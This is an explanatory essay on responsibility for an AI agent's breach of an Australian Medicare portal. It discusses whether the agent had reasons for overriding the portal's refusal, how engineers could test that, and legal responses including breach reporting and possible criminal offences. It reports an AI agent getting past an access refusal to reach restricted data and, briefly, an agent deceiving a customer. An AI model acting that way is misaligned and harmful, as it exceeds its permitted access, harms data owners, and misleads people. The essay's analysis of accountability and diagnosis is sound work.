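| Was the agent's design defective? | Mostly not, though its reasons may help to show what went wrong |
| Did a manager use the agent to cheat customers? | No, it depends on the manager's intention |
| Did the agent itself try to deceive a customer? | Yes |
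| Could the agent itself deserve blame? | Yes, but having a reason would not be enough |

Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on the agent's reasons. A false claim that refunds take 30 days, for example, could be an attempt to deceive or an honest mistake, and the counterfactual test of intent could help to show which. Either way, the shop can be negligent for leaving the error uncorrected.

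### What it would add to say that the agent had a reason

The Medicare agent's most obvious motivating reason is that the portal held the figures it had been asked to find. The portal's refusal was a normative reason to stop. Albanese's remark suggests that the agent understood the refusal and overrode it, but the agent may have mistaken the refusal for a technical fault, like a page that fails to load. Or it may have been repeating a habit of getting round obstacles, which training had rewarded, without taking either reason into account.

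Engineers could try to distinguish these explanations on a copy of the site. If a plain notice that entry is forbidden kept the agent out, it had probably misunderstood the original refusal. If it ignored the notice but stayed out when it already had the figures, it was probably entering to get them. If it went in even when it had the figures, it would look more like it was acting out of habit. The first problem calls for clearer refusals, the second for training that gives prohibitions more weight, and the third for training tasks that don't reward getting around obstacles. Knowing which explanation is correct would also help OpenAI predict what similar agents might do and decide what precautions to take.

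None of this would excuse OpenAI. When a human contractor breaks into a website for her client, she is responsible, and the client may be too. If the agent had a reason but cannot fittingly be blamed, nobody in the contractor's position shares the blame with the company. Sanctioning the agent would achieve little in any case, since it has no money or licence to lose, and retraining it would be a repair rather than a punishment.

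The agent's intentions could still matter in criminal law. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, though Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies will have to report breaches, and a new regulator will be able to penalise them. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by AI systems.

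HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. But the police said only that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. One offence in Australia's Criminal Code covers a person who intentionally accesses restricted data, knowing the access is unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend the breach, and an agent is not legally a person.

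Under Australian law, a company can be guilty of failing to prevent foreign bribery when an associate pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. The associate must normally have committed the bribery offence, including its mental elements. If parliament copied this model for AI systems, a court might have to decide whether an agent intended to enter a website and knew that it was not allowed to. Parliament could avoid that question by defining the new offence by what the agent did and what the company failed to do.
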